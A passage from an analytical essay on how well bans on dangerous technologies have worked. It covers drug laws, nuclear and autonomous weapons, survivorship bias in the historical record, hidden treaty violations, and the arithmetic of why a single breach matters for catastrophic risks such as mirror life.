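Drug laws are a more worrying case because they drastically reduced scientific research on the banned drugs, while criminals went on inventing new drugs and ways to make them. If a ban on a dangerous pathogen worked the same way, it would prevent the researchers most likely to find a treatment from working on it, without stopping the people it was meant to stop.

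Nuclear weapons are evidence that governments sometimes restrain themselves even over things they want. Many governments have wanted the bomb and few have it, but the fissile material it requires is scarce, which makes cheating slow and fairly visible.

Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, are a current test case for bans. Armies want them, and software is easy to hide. In October 2026, 163 states supported negotiating an instrument on them. After more than ten years of discussion, a conference in November gave experts two years to develop one, but did not agree that it would be legally binding. The same conference failed to review the laser protocol's parent convention. The UN's disarmament chief said a binding treaty is still possible, according to Anews. The contrast with blinding lasers is consistent with the idea that governments find it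 easiest to ban weapons they can do without.

### Technologies that left no trace

The record of bans is also a biased sample. Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* that people remember frightening new weapons and failed treaties, while proposed technologies that nobody built are mostly forgotten. Suppose governments tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with 50. If historians noticed 90 per cent of the failures but only 10 per cent of the successes, they would know of 45 failures and five successes, and would conclude that restraint works one time in ten instead of one time in two.

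Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments began or considered ended without a bomb. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. For centuries investors neglected mechanised sawmills in England because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

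A long list of abandoned technologies can make restraint look easier than it is, though, because giving up a technology that would have failed anyway doesn't show that people can give up one that works. It is hard to see what target would have needed Teller's bomb. Maas's list also includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as risky, and early electric cars. He attributes the cars' decline partly to fashion, but they also had poor batteries. Maas accepts that motives are hard to untangle, but he thinks that in a few cases governments stopped because of real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

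Secrecy biases the record in the other direction, because hidden violations make bans look successful. By 1988, the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 13 years and no violation had been proven, despite suspicions about Sverdlovsk, yet the Soviet Union had an enormous biological weapons programme. Some bans that appear to be working today may look as bad in 2040. The record also can't include a violation that killed everyone, since nobody would have survived to record it, so the absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

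### When one violation is enough

Stopping 99 per cent of the world's CFC production prevents about 99 per cent of the damage that production would have done. The ozone layer can recover despite a few illegal foam factories, and the authorities have years to find them. A chemical weapons ban that most governments obey also prevents most of the deaths those weapons would cause, though it did not protect the people of Ghouta from chemical attack.

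The arithmetic is different for a dominant recipe for ruin, because one use could end everything. If each of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking a similar ban over some period, the chance that at least one would break it would be 86 per cent. Each member's chance would have to be about 1 in 1,800 for there to be a 90 per cent chance of no violations. These figures cover only governments, whereas Bostrom's easy bomb would leave the decision to individuals.

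He Jiankui's experiment is the closest parallel among these cases. If 1,000 laboratories could have done the same thing in 2018, 99.9 per cent of them obeyed. Because the harm was confined to a few children, China could punish him and tighten its law. If he had released an organism that nobody could contain, imprisoning him would not have limited the harm. Mirror life has several of the features that helped other bans, including little obvious use and safer substitutes, but one laboratory like his would be enough to defeat a ban on it.

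Most of the major breaches described here came to light late. Soviet scientists worked for nearly two decades before their government admitted the breach, inspectors found some of Assad's rockets 13 years after the Ghouta attack, and the CFC-11 factories ran for about six years before anyone reported the rise in emissions. Each treaty regime could recover because its members survived the breach and could learn from it.

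Forbidding the earlier steps towards a technology can make a ban safer, because the first violation is then not yet a disaster. Suppose five groups try to break a ban, and the authorities have a 70 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 83 per cent. If each group must pass three forbidden stages, with a separate 70 per cent chance of being caught at each, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. This works against small groups that have to buy materials and recruit helpers. It would have worked much less well against Biopreparat, because the Soviet government, which was responsible for catching violators, was running the programme and could hide every stage with one decision.
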